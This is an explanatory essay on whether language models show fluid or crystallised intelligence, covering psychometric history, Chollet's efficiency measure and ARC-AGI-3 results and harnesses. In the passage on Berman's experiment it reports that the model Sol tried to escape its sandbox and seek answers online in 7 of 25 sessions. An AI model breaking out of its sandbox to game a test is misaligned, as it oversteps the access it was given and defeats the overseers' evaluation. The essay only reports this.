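Longer calculations leave more chances for error. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, measured this with a Boolean algebra problem that amounts to a puzzle about switches. A hidden machine has 12 switches and a list of rules, each naming three switches. A rule fires if it is active and all three of its switches are on. The machine outputs 1 if an odd number of rules fire, and 0 otherwise.

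The model receives the rules found so far and 32 new examples, and has to identify the next rule. For each example, it can work out whether an odd or even number of the known rules fired, and so whether the new rule fired. It then looks for the three switches that fit all the examples. There are 220 possible answers, so a guess is right less than 0.5% of the time.

The method stays the same as the number of known rules grows, but it takes more checks. About half of the known rules are active in each example, so going through all 32 examples takes about 240 checks with 15 known rules, 2,000 with 127, and 4,100 with 255. A single wrong check reverses the result for that example.

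Koplow and colleagues tested two strong models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code:

| Known rules | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

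(Server errors cut short four more of Sol's attempts with code at 255 rules.)

The benefit came from running the code, not just from thinking to write it. The team let two smaller models solve a step with code, left the working program and its output in the prompt, and switched off code execution for the next step. Accuracy dropped to about chance, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help.

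This is good evidence that tools prevent errors from building up in long, exact calculations. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can find a method for an unfamiliar kind of problem, because the method here is fairly simple and never changes. The team also supplied the correct earlier rules at every step, so no model had to build on its own mistakes. Outside such puzzles, a program helps only with the parts of a task that somebody can write down as a procedure. If a model misunderstands what a customer wants, a program that runs correctly will still produce the wrong result.

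### Letting the weights change

Adding more receipts to the prompt will never help the model that has learned only about apples, because its weights discard the information about pears. Further training on receipts that charge for pears could fix this. In test-time training, a program briefly trains the model on the examples in the current prompt, lets it answer, and then usually restores the old weights. Continual learning keeps the changes so that later tasks can benefit from them.

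In the letter puzzles, Zhao and colleagues found that their models quickly mastered an unfamiliar combination once it made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. But as Goedecke points out in his summary, this fixes only the pattern in the new data, so the next unfamiliar combination would need its own examples.

Learning something new can also weaken older skills. When Zhao and colleagues increased the share of one-step puzzles in a fixed amount of training data, the models got better at those and worse at two-step puzzles. Test-time training avoids lasting damage by restoring the weights, but the model then has to learn the same thing again the next time. Continual learning keeps what the model has learned, at the risk of weakening older skills. Nobody has a dependable way to keep new learning and protect older skills in a large model that many people use.

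Another unsolved problem is where the correct answers for training should come from. A prompt with worked examples supplies them, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation may not find out whether it acted correctly until much later, if at all. Training on its own unchecked guesses could make its mistakes permanent. Users could also deliberately teach it bad behaviour, which makes safety checks after each change even more necessary.

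For now, developers mostly keep the weights fixed and have the harness save notes that the model can read later. Notes are easy to inspect and delete, and they work well for facts and procedures that the model can already use. But they are part of the prompt, so they have the same limits as other in-context learning. For example, the apple model would not learn that pears cost money even if its notes contained a thousand receipts.

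## Fluid intelligence, and whether language models have it

A model that can only reuse what it learned in training has crystallised intelligence but little fluid intelligence. Psychologists drew this distinction in the 1940s to explain differences among people. The evidence came from brain injuries, ageing and test scores, so the distinction may not apply to machines.

### Brain injuries and a store of solutions

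In the late 1930s the psychologist Donald Hebb tested patients in Montreal who had had part of their brain removed to treat epilepsy. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) describes one of them, a man of 30 who had lost tissue from his right temporal lobe eight years earlier. He scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests, better than about 93% of people, but below average on tests with mazes and blocks. Hebb remarked that anyone who gave the man a standard intelligence test and talked with him might have concluded that his intelligence was unharmed.

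Hebb also noticed that brain injuries early in life lowered both kinds of score, while injuries in adulthood often spared vocabulary. He inferred that people need a certain intellectual power to acquire an ability but not to keep it. He called this power "intelligence A" and the lasting changes it produces "intelligence B". On this view, an adult's intelligence consists partly of "a store of solutions, so to speak, for common problems".

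Raymond Cattell, who was trying to build an intelligence test free of cultural bias, heard Hebb present these ideas in September 1941. Later that month he sent Hebb a draft that used the terms "fluid" and "crystallized". Hebb replied that the hypothesis duplicated his own, and Cattell conceded that Hebb had already stated about two-thirds of it. In his 1943 paper, Cattell described fluid ability as a general ability to "perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old", which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. He described crystallised ability as habits in a particular field that were built up through fluid ability but no longer depend on it.

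Cattell's student John Horn later illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear a shoe on it, and half of the others are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Somebody who knows algebra can let x be the number of one-legged patients and write the total as x + 2 × (100 − x)/2, which is 100. A child who has never learned algebra might reason that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, and so do the one-legged patients, so there must be 100 shoes. Both methods give the right answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone which kind of intelligence produced it.

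### Two factors from a table of correlations

Cattell tested the theory in 1963 on 277 schoolchildren. According to Quantargo, a data-science site, he used twelve cognitive measures, eight from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's tests of mental abilities and four "culture fair" puzzles, which were meant to need little schooling. Cattell then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between many scores.

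For example, suppose two puzzle tests have a correlation of 0.6, two vocabulary tests also have a correlation of 0.6, and any puzzle test has a correlation of 0.3 with any vocabulary test. If a single ability explained these correlations, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their correlations with that ability. The product of the two correlations within types would then equal the product of two correlations across types that together cover all four tests. But 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36, and 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09. Two abilities with a correlation of 0.5, one for each type of test, would fit the numbers exactly. Cattell's data also fitted two general factors better than one.

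The number of factors depends partly on the analyst. Schneider (2025), in *Horn & Cattell (1966)*, reanalysed a later study of 297 people. When he extracted two factors, they resembled the original fluid and crystallised pair. Horn's method, which keeps only factors stronger than those in random data, suggested four or perhaps five. With four, visual ability separated from fluid reasoning.

Factors also describe how people differ, not how a mind works. A study of why some people walk faster than others would find no "number of legs" factor, because nearly everybody has two, even though legs are essential for walking. Factor analysis would likewise miss an ability that everyone shared equally.

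### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

François Chollet, the designer of the ARC puzzles, proposed a definition in 2019 that doesn't depend on comparing people. His concern was that a high score may reflect the amount of practice behind it. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his tests, explains that unlimited data or built-in knowledge lets developers "buy" skill, which hides how well a system generalises. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is:

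intelligence = skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the task differs greatly from what the training cases show. The full measure averages the result over a chosen range of tasks and over different ways of training the system for each.

Suppose two solvers both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and so would get the same score on an ordinary test. Neither has any relevant prior knowledge, but one needed 10 examples and the other 10 million. The first scores 0.9 × 0.5/10 = 0.045 on this measure and the second 0.000000045, a million times less.

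Suppose the first solver is an adult whose upbringing was equivalent to 9,999,990 examples. The two solvers then tie. Any comparison between a person and a language model therefore depends heavily on how we weigh a childhood and millions of years of evolution against trillions of tokens of text, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. The same problem affects in-context learning. A model that learns a task from three examples in its prompt looks very efficient if we ignore its pretraining but very inefficient if we count all of it.

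Counting examples is a simplification. In the full measure, experience is the information about the solution that a system receives and doesn't already have. Information that a system fails to absorb from one example counts again if it appears in the next.

Chollet's difficulty term compares the shortest program that fits the training cases with the shortest program that solves the whole task. For two-digit sums, the first program probably adds column by column, and it would need little change to handle six-digit sums. The jump to longer sums therefore has low difficulty, and a system gets little credit for making it, even though Shintani's small network failed at a jump of just one digit. So a case can be far outside a particular network's training distribution and still count as easy by this measure.

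Nobody can compute the full measure, because no general method finds shortest programs. Computing it would also require knowing how much of each solution a brain or a model with a trillion weights already contains, choosing the tasks, and deciding how much each one matters. The ARC tests approximate the measure by giving only a few examples of each puzzle and relying on ideas that young children have, such as objects and counting.

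They also avoid language, as Cattell's culture-fair tests did. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions this choice for tests of general intelligence, on the grounds that language is a basic human capacity and not in itself crystallised knowledge. That objection is reasonable for people, but avoiding text is useful when testing language models because outsiders can rarely tell which texts resemble the training data.

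*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. For instance, a doctor who solves a baffling case after thirty years of practice scores lower under the formula than a student who solves it by the same reasoning, because the formula divides by experience and the doctor has more of it.

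Chollet's idea also differs from Cattell's. A model with fixed weights might work out a new problem and retain nothing, which would show fluid ability in Cattell's sense without a lasting gain in skill.

### A cause of generalisation, or a name for it

Saying that a model solved an unfamiliar problem because it has fluid intelligence may not explain anything. If fluid intelligence just means the ability to solve problems for which no learned solution is available, the statement restates the result. The playwright Molière mocked doctors for a similar explanation, that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

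Psychologists have had a similar argument about general intelligence, or g, the factor common to nearly all mental tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes g as a statistical summary of scores from g as a mental cause of those scores. The summary doesn't establish the cause because, as Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916, tests can correlate merely by drawing on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose people have 100 unrelated abilities, and each test draws equally on 50 of them picked at random. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5, even though nobody in this example has any general ability.

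Studies of people offer more than correlations. Fluid scores fall with age while vocabulary holds up, and Hebb's patients lost some abilities while keeping others. This is good evidence that solving new problems requires something that using old skills doesn't, but it doesn't show that the difference is a single ability.

The evidence from language models is much weaker. Krakauer treated models as if they were people taking a battery of tests. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people. But the models came out over several years, with later ones better at everything, and they learned from overlapping text. Either of these could make their scores correlate without any shared mechanism. The factor's share fell to 64% in models released after September 2024, when reasoning models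 arrived, which might mean that models have begun to specialise. Krakauer acknowledges, however, that this group included only four models.

In a larger analysis of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They called it achievement rather than intelligence, compared it to crystallised intelligence, and found little sign of a fluid factor. Their work appeared in 2024, before reasoning models were common, and factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests measure. The result also depends heavily on the choice of tests and models. An earlier analysis of 29 models, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found three separate factors.

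A measure of fluid intelligence should at least predict something that a measure of knowledge doesn't. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity in language models, scores correlated at 0.55 with performance on letter-string puzzles in altered alphabets, which stood in for fluid reasoning, and at 0.62 with a test of general knowledge. The difference could easily be due to chance. Creativity may draw on both abilities, or the puzzles and the knowledge test may largely measure the same thing in language models.

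A more direct test would measure models on one kind of unfamiliar task, adjust for their skill on familiar tasks, and check whether the remaining differences predict success on another kind of unfamiliar task. They should if generalisation depends on a single ability. Boglioni and colleagues ran almost exactly this test and found no consistent relation, though only in small models and on one type of language task. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that such an ability exists. The agents they tested did about equally well on ordinary Python bugs but very differently in obscure programming languages, so something other than skill at familiar programming must separate them. Part of it was probably a learned skill, however, since a small library of Python tools greatly helped one of the weaker agents.

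Researchers can also disrupt parts of a language model, roughly as surgeons removed parts of the brain in Hebb's patients. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1% of the network's units that mattered most. They then disrupted those units by replacing their activity with what it would have been on a slightly different problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same area, but by only 2.5 on tasks in other areas.

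If a single mechanism handled all three kinds of reasoning, damaging the units found with one kind should have harmed the others much more than it did. But the method could have missed such a mechanism. Han and colleagues found the important units by comparing near-identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so they would have missed any process that ran identically on both. They also chose the tasks to represent the four areas and didn't try to make them unfamiliar.

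On present evidence, "fluid intelligence" is a useful name for what a language model does when it solves an unfamiliar problem, but it doesn't yet explain how the model does it. A good result on one unfamiliar task gives only limited grounds for expecting a good result on another.

### The "mostly crystallised" hypothesis

One hypothesis put forward in 2026 is that language models have mostly crystallised intelligence. On this view, training gives them an enormous stock of patterns that makes them skilful at many tasks, but they handle new problems much worse than people who match them on familiar ones. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) reviews recent research and reaches the related conclusion that language models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising on reasoning tasks.

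The hypothesis treats fluid and crystallised intelligence as two ends of a scale, on which a pattern is more fluid the more tasks it applies to. At the crystallised end are rules of thumb that work only in a narrow setting. At the fluid end is a solver that understands how the world works, can make sense of almost any situation, and invents new tools and concepts when the old ones don't fit.

This hypothesis leads to testable predictions. Progress should be fastest where developers can easily generate training problems and check the answers automatically, as in coding and mathematics. Success on short, well-defined tasks should overstate how well a model will do on projects that last for months, because the training data contain fewer such projects and a model may fail to identify which of its learned rules apply. Models should also do badly in games designed so that the usual rules of thumb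 fail, such as a chess variant in which controlling the centre is a mistake. Even so, the hypothesis's author thought there was only about a 20% chance that weak fluid intelligence would seriously slow AI progress.

The author also acknowledged some evidence against this view. Models have improved in many areas at once, which suggests that some of what they learn is general. Their chess has improved a lot since 2023, although the number of chess games in their training text has probably changed little. Reasoning models get better answers by thinking for longer, which wouldn't help much if they were only retrieving stored patterns.

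The chess results of Pleiss and colleagues support both sides. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o mostly in common positions, as expected if it had mainly acquired more patterns. But more reasoning made GPT-5 much better in scrambled positions too, which is hard to explain by patterns tied to familiar positions.

The hypothesis correctly predicted that models would advance quickly in mathematics, but mathematics is still a harder case for it. According to Liu's notes, a mathematician at Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. Nobody had a solution to learn before then, so finding the proof took fluid intelligence by the usual definition, though it isn't clear from the notes how much of that was the model's. This makes it hard to defend a version of the hypothesis in which models only retrieve solutions. A weaker version could still be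 true if models need far more practice in a field than people do before they can solve new problems in it.

One reply to the hypothesis is that the strategies people use to explore can themselves be crystallised. An agent trained on many varied tasks might learn to try an easy test first, change one thing at a time, write down what failed, and drop a guess when the results contradict it. Together, these learned habits are much of what a solver needs when it has no learned solution. Hebb already included "methods of approach" in an adult's store of solutions.

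If this is right, more varied training will make models look more fluid, and the distinction will be much less useful for predicting where they fail. It would still matter when the habits are wrong for the situation. For example, an agent that has learned to experiment freely in software may do harm when each experiment uses up a patient's only blood sample.

### Strange intelligence

Even if fluid and crystallised intelligence are distinct in people, they may not be distinct in machines. A hard puzzle is a good test for a person because people who solve such puzzles tend to be good at other things too, but this link is known from humans and needn't hold for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, therefore argue that a language model's above-average IQ score doesn't show that it has the broad abilities we would expect in a person with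 the same score.

They call intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. A strange intelligence may combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make, even within one field, so a bizarre mistake is also weak evidence against a system's general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and this might look just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them.

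Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject a single scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They point out that there are countless goals and environments, with no correct way to weight them. Suppose a model scores 95 in mathematics and 40 at interpreting everyday scenes, while a person scores 60 and 95. With equal weights, the person scores higher overall, by 77.5 to 67.5. If mathematics counts for 80%, the model scores higher, by 84 to 67. They think there is also no correct way to weight fluid against crystallised intelligence, since fluid intelligence concerns adapting and crystallised intelligence concerns succeeding at what one already knows.

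This argument holds only if each system is better than the other at something, because a system that was better at everything would rank first whatever the weights. Language models also often improve on all abilities together, as Krakauer's correlations show, so a single scale can work tolerably well for comparing language models and still fail for comparing a model with a person.

Han and colleagues found that tasks which share a brain network in people also tend to share units in language models. When they grouped 46 tasks only by which units each one used, the groups closely matched the four areas known from brain research. In GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks, the language tasks formed their own group, but the three kinds of reasoning didn't separate from each other. Learning to solve the problems may itself push a system towards this division. But a similar division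 doesn't mean that the units work as brain cells do, or that models and people will make the same mistakes.

The idea of strange intelligence implies that we can't safely infer a model's untested abilities from what we know of people, though it doesn't predict where a given model will fail. A person who can prove a hard theorem can almost certainly learn the rules of a simple new game in a few minutes. For a language model, researchers have to test this separately and record how many attempts the model needed as well as whether it won.

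## The ARC tests of learning unfamiliar puzzles and games

François Chollet's ARC tests measure whether a solver can work out rules it hasn't seen before. The newest one, ARC-AGI-3, also measures how many moves the solver needs. Between March and November 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 100%. Before treating this as a rise in fluid intelligence, we need to know which games the models played, what software they used, and how much they had practised on similar games.

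### Puzzles on a grid

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consist of still pictures. Each puzzle has two to six pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For instance, if the blue squares in each pair drop to the bottom while the red ones stay put, the solver must draw where the new grid's blue squares would land. Every puzzle has its own rule, as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

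ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine two or more rules. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's (2026) technical report on the newest test.

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, the best competition score was 53.5%, achieved using test-time training. That December, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 87.5% on a different, semi-private set with a very large computing budget, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The top competition score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 24% in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and 91.25% in 2026.

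### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pictures with small video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. A language model receives the screen as text, with a prompt stating that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. The prompt doesn't explain the rules or what counts as winning.

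In the public game ls20, the player sees a maze with a small block in it and a symbol in a corner of the screen. The direction keys move the block, and every move shortens a bar. If the bar runs out, the player loses one of three lives. One tile in the maze turns the symbol by 90 degrees each time the block moves onto it. An exit elsewhere in the maze has its own symbol and opens only if the two symbols match. To win the first level, the player has to move the block onto the tile until the symbols match and then go to the exit. The player sees no explanation on the screen that the tile, the symbol and the exit are connected. Later levels add tiles that change the symbol's colour or shape.

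The foundation calculates that a player pressing keys at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning that first level. First levels are meant to be easy, and later ones combine everything the player has learned.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the model took compared with people who were also playing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

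If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people needed. A model can score slightly above 100% on a level by using fewer actions than the human figure, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%.

Later levels count for more. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 21 in a six-level game. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29%. A model that finishes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. Similar scores can therefore come from a model that never finishes and one that always finishes slowly.

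ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, usually out of ten who tried it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all 10 people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only 6 of the 12 who tried tr87 did. The human baseline for a level is the median result among those who completed it (or the worse of the middle two if their number is even), so people who got stuck don't affect it. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% therefore does far better than a typical person.

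The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test models that run on their developers' computers, which carries a small risk that the games will leak. It keeps another 55 fully private games for its competition. ARC Prize designed the semi-private and fully private games to be out of distribution relative to the public ones, with mostly different mechanics.

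### Scores from March to November

For its official results, ARC Prize runs models on the semi-private games with what it now calls the standard harness. In this harness, the model gets no tools, but it can leave notes for itself in its replies. Since September, ARC Prize has also published results with a provider adapter, a harness that uses the developer's system for keeping a model's earlier reasoning.

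| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for the two November models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). (The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Claude Fable 5.2's score as 79% in November.) Faisal reports an even wider gap between the two harnesses for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with a provider adapter.

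### Memory between moves

Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled its developers because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize had already studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored under 1%, and had identified recurring errors in their reasoning. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders argue in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that much of Sol's difficulty came from the harness.

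The official harness discarded Sol's chain of thought after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 screens, while some levels take people around 50 moves.

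OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the chain of thought from one move to the next, and compaction replaces a history that has grown too long with a summary. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

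OpenAI sells access to these settings, so it stood to gain from this result. But ARC Prize then found a large effect on the semi-private games, which OpenAI doesn't control. GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the provider adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every effort level from medium up. Perhaps the model used much of its extra reasoning under the standard harness to reconstruct what it had worked out on earlier turns.

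Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so its lower score with the standard one doesn't show that it couldn't work out the games. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the provider adapter is a better test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The adapter contains no advice about the games, since it uses the same kind of memory as OpenAI's ordinary products.

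ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It says the model turned what happened on the screen into logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan its actions. ARC Prize had told the people it tested nothing about the games either, and paid them $5 for each game they finished, regardless of how many actions they took. Some tried to use fewer actions anyway, by restarting a level once they had found a solution. OpenAI says models aren't told how they will be scored.

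Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason with no time limit before each one, while ARC Prize stopped people after 30 minutes. Astra's result therefore shows that it needed less information from the game than most people did, but not that it needed less reasoning.

### Writing a game's rules as a program

Other harnesses let a model write and run code. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model write its theory of a game as a program. The model first decides which groups of cells are objects and what can change about them. In ls20, it might track the block's position, the symbol's direction and the number of moves left.

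The model then writes code that predicts the next screen after each action, and tests it against the record of the game so far. If the code predicts that the symbol will stay the same when the block crosses a tile, but the record shows that it turned, the model has to revise the code. Once the predictions match the record, the model can search for a winning sequence inside the program. It can try a thousand sequences there without using any moves in the real game. Keeping the rules in a file also makes the model less likely to lose track of its earlier reasoning.

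Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with Sol. These scores are somewhat generous because, when Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, the team ran Fable 5 on it and kept the higher score. They did the same for Sol, rerunning those games with a higher reasoning setting.

By August, at least one model wrote such programs without being told to. The developer Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 an ordinary coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of the game, with no advice on how to play. It scored 96.2% on the public games in a single pass, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). It wrote 269 programs totalling nearly 12,700 lines. These included code to read the screen in all 25 games, search functions in 23 and a working simulator in 9.

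Berman's experiment also shows that the harness doesn't fully explain the results. Sol scored only 73.7% with the same instructions in OpenAI's equivalent coding environment, and used about three times as many actions as Opus 5. Sol also tried to escape from the sandbox (the closed-off system it was running in) and look for answers on the internet in 7 of its 25 sessions, which Opus 5 never did.

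NVIDIA (2026) reports a score of 100% on the public games, also with Opus 5. Its system, AVO, keeps a lasting memory, uses coding tools, and has a supervisor that steps in when the main agent stops making progress. NVIDIA first built AVO to write faster code for graphics chips and adapted it to the games by changing only the tools and the scoring, so its success is less likely to have depended on advice designed for ARC.

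NVIDIA presents this as a rise from 30% to 100%, and 新智元 makes a similar comparison for Berman's result. Both comparisons exaggerate the effect of the harness, because the 30% comes from the official leaderboard, which uses the harder semi-private games. With the same official harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones.

A high score on the public games can also be worthless as evidence of learning. The ARC Prize Foundation showed this by releasing a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of people who had solved them. It also tested harnesses that researchers had built around three of the public games. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that contained a strategy suited to that game. The strategy didn't help on BP35, another unfamiliar game, where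 the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

Even a harness built around programs can do badly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists self-reported results, includes one system that kept its account of each game in Python files and scored 19.8% on the public games. OPINE-World, in which one agent plays while another rewrites and tests a program that models the game, scored 78.4%.

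### The competition on private games

In ARC Prize's annual competition, teams submit systems that must run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the leading companies' models. The results came out on 4 December 2026. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for its grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Nobody won that track's $700,000 grand prize, which requires 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

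One of the top systems used an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose 176 billion weights the team compressed to fit on the competition's hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes how it plays. Each agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions. It then writes the confirmed rules, the ideas it has ruled out and any reusable code to files, which stay available after the conversation gets too long for the model to read at once. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, with one graphics card and nine hours. (On this leaderboard the scores are public, but the games aren't.)

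The system did not train its weights on the test games, so whatever it learned about a game was in its prompt and files. This is good evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn rules that are new to it. The model may still have had relevant practice, since one submission in each track used weights that the team had trained further by reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that the results came from many design and training choices together.

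The ARC Prize Foundation counts ARC-AGI-3 as beaten when a system matches human efficiency on new games, averaged across the private sets. GPT-6.2 Astra has matched human efficiency on the semi-private games. The foundation reserves the fully private games for its competition, and no competition system has come close to 100% on them.

### Practice on similar puzzles

A high score is weaker evidence of fluid intelligence if the solver has practised on very similar problems. The foundation believes this has happened with the first two ARC tests, either by accident or on purpose. When it checked Gemini 3's results on ARC-AGI-2, it found that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles use those colours for 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours. The model had evidently learned from a good deal of ARC material.

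Knowing the colours isn't enough to solve a puzzle with a new rule, but a developer can have a model invent and solve thousands of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. With millions of such puzzles, the model may have practised something close to the hidden ones. Vakde says in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles already appears in its training puzzles. Vakde's small transformer learned only from those puzzles, including the examples in the evaluation puzzles but not their answers. It scored 44% on the public evaluation set, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. So a solver can get quite far on ARC-AGI-1 by recombining familiar concepts.

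Developers could also build thousands of games that resemble those in ARC-AGI-3. They have had the public games to copy since March, along with 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing them. Developers don't disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to tell whether they have done this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only for the public set, so outsiders can't look for signs of it in the semi-private games either.

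There is some evidence that the models' ability isn't limited to ARC's games. OpenAI cites a run in which Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after Sol's training data ends. But the game is a sequel, so Sol may have learned a lot about how to play it from text about the original.

People bring practice to the games too. The foundation kept letters, numbers and cultural symbols out of the games, and required each one to differ from existing games. But most of the testers had probably played video games, and would know that keys move things and a shrinking bar is usually a bad sign. If models learned similar habits from thousands of practice games, it would be unfair to dismiss their scores on hidden games with different rules. Such practice still limits what we can infer from the scores, because habits that work in small grid games may be useless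 for other tasks, such as running a warehouse.

### Price and human design

Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account the experience a solver needs, but ARC-AGI-3 measures only the experience the solver gets from the game. The score doesn't include a model's training data or the computation it does between moves. The best GPT-6 Astra result cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, so a person cost roughly $13 to $21 a game.

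This gap may not last. Berman's run with Opus 5 cost $540 for 25 games, or about $22 each, although these were the easier public games. A high cost is good reason to doubt that a model learns as efficiently as a person, but it is little evidence that the model failed to learn the rules.

Human design in the harness is a better reason for doubt, but how strong a reason depends on the harness. Schema has the model identify objects, write down the rules and test them, so its designers supplied part of the method. The Duke harness seems to have supplied a strategy for particular games. The provider adapter supplied only memory, and Opus 5 chose its own method in Berman's experiment. The results with these two simpler harnesses are therefore better evidence about the models.

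### A solver with no neural network

Case and Danger built AlexNot to find out how well a program can solve ARC puzzles without a neural network. It searches for a short program that turns the input grid of every example into its output grid. The search starts with simple candidates and repeatedly varies the better ones, much as evolution does. It uses hand-written pattern detectors to help choose which operations to try.

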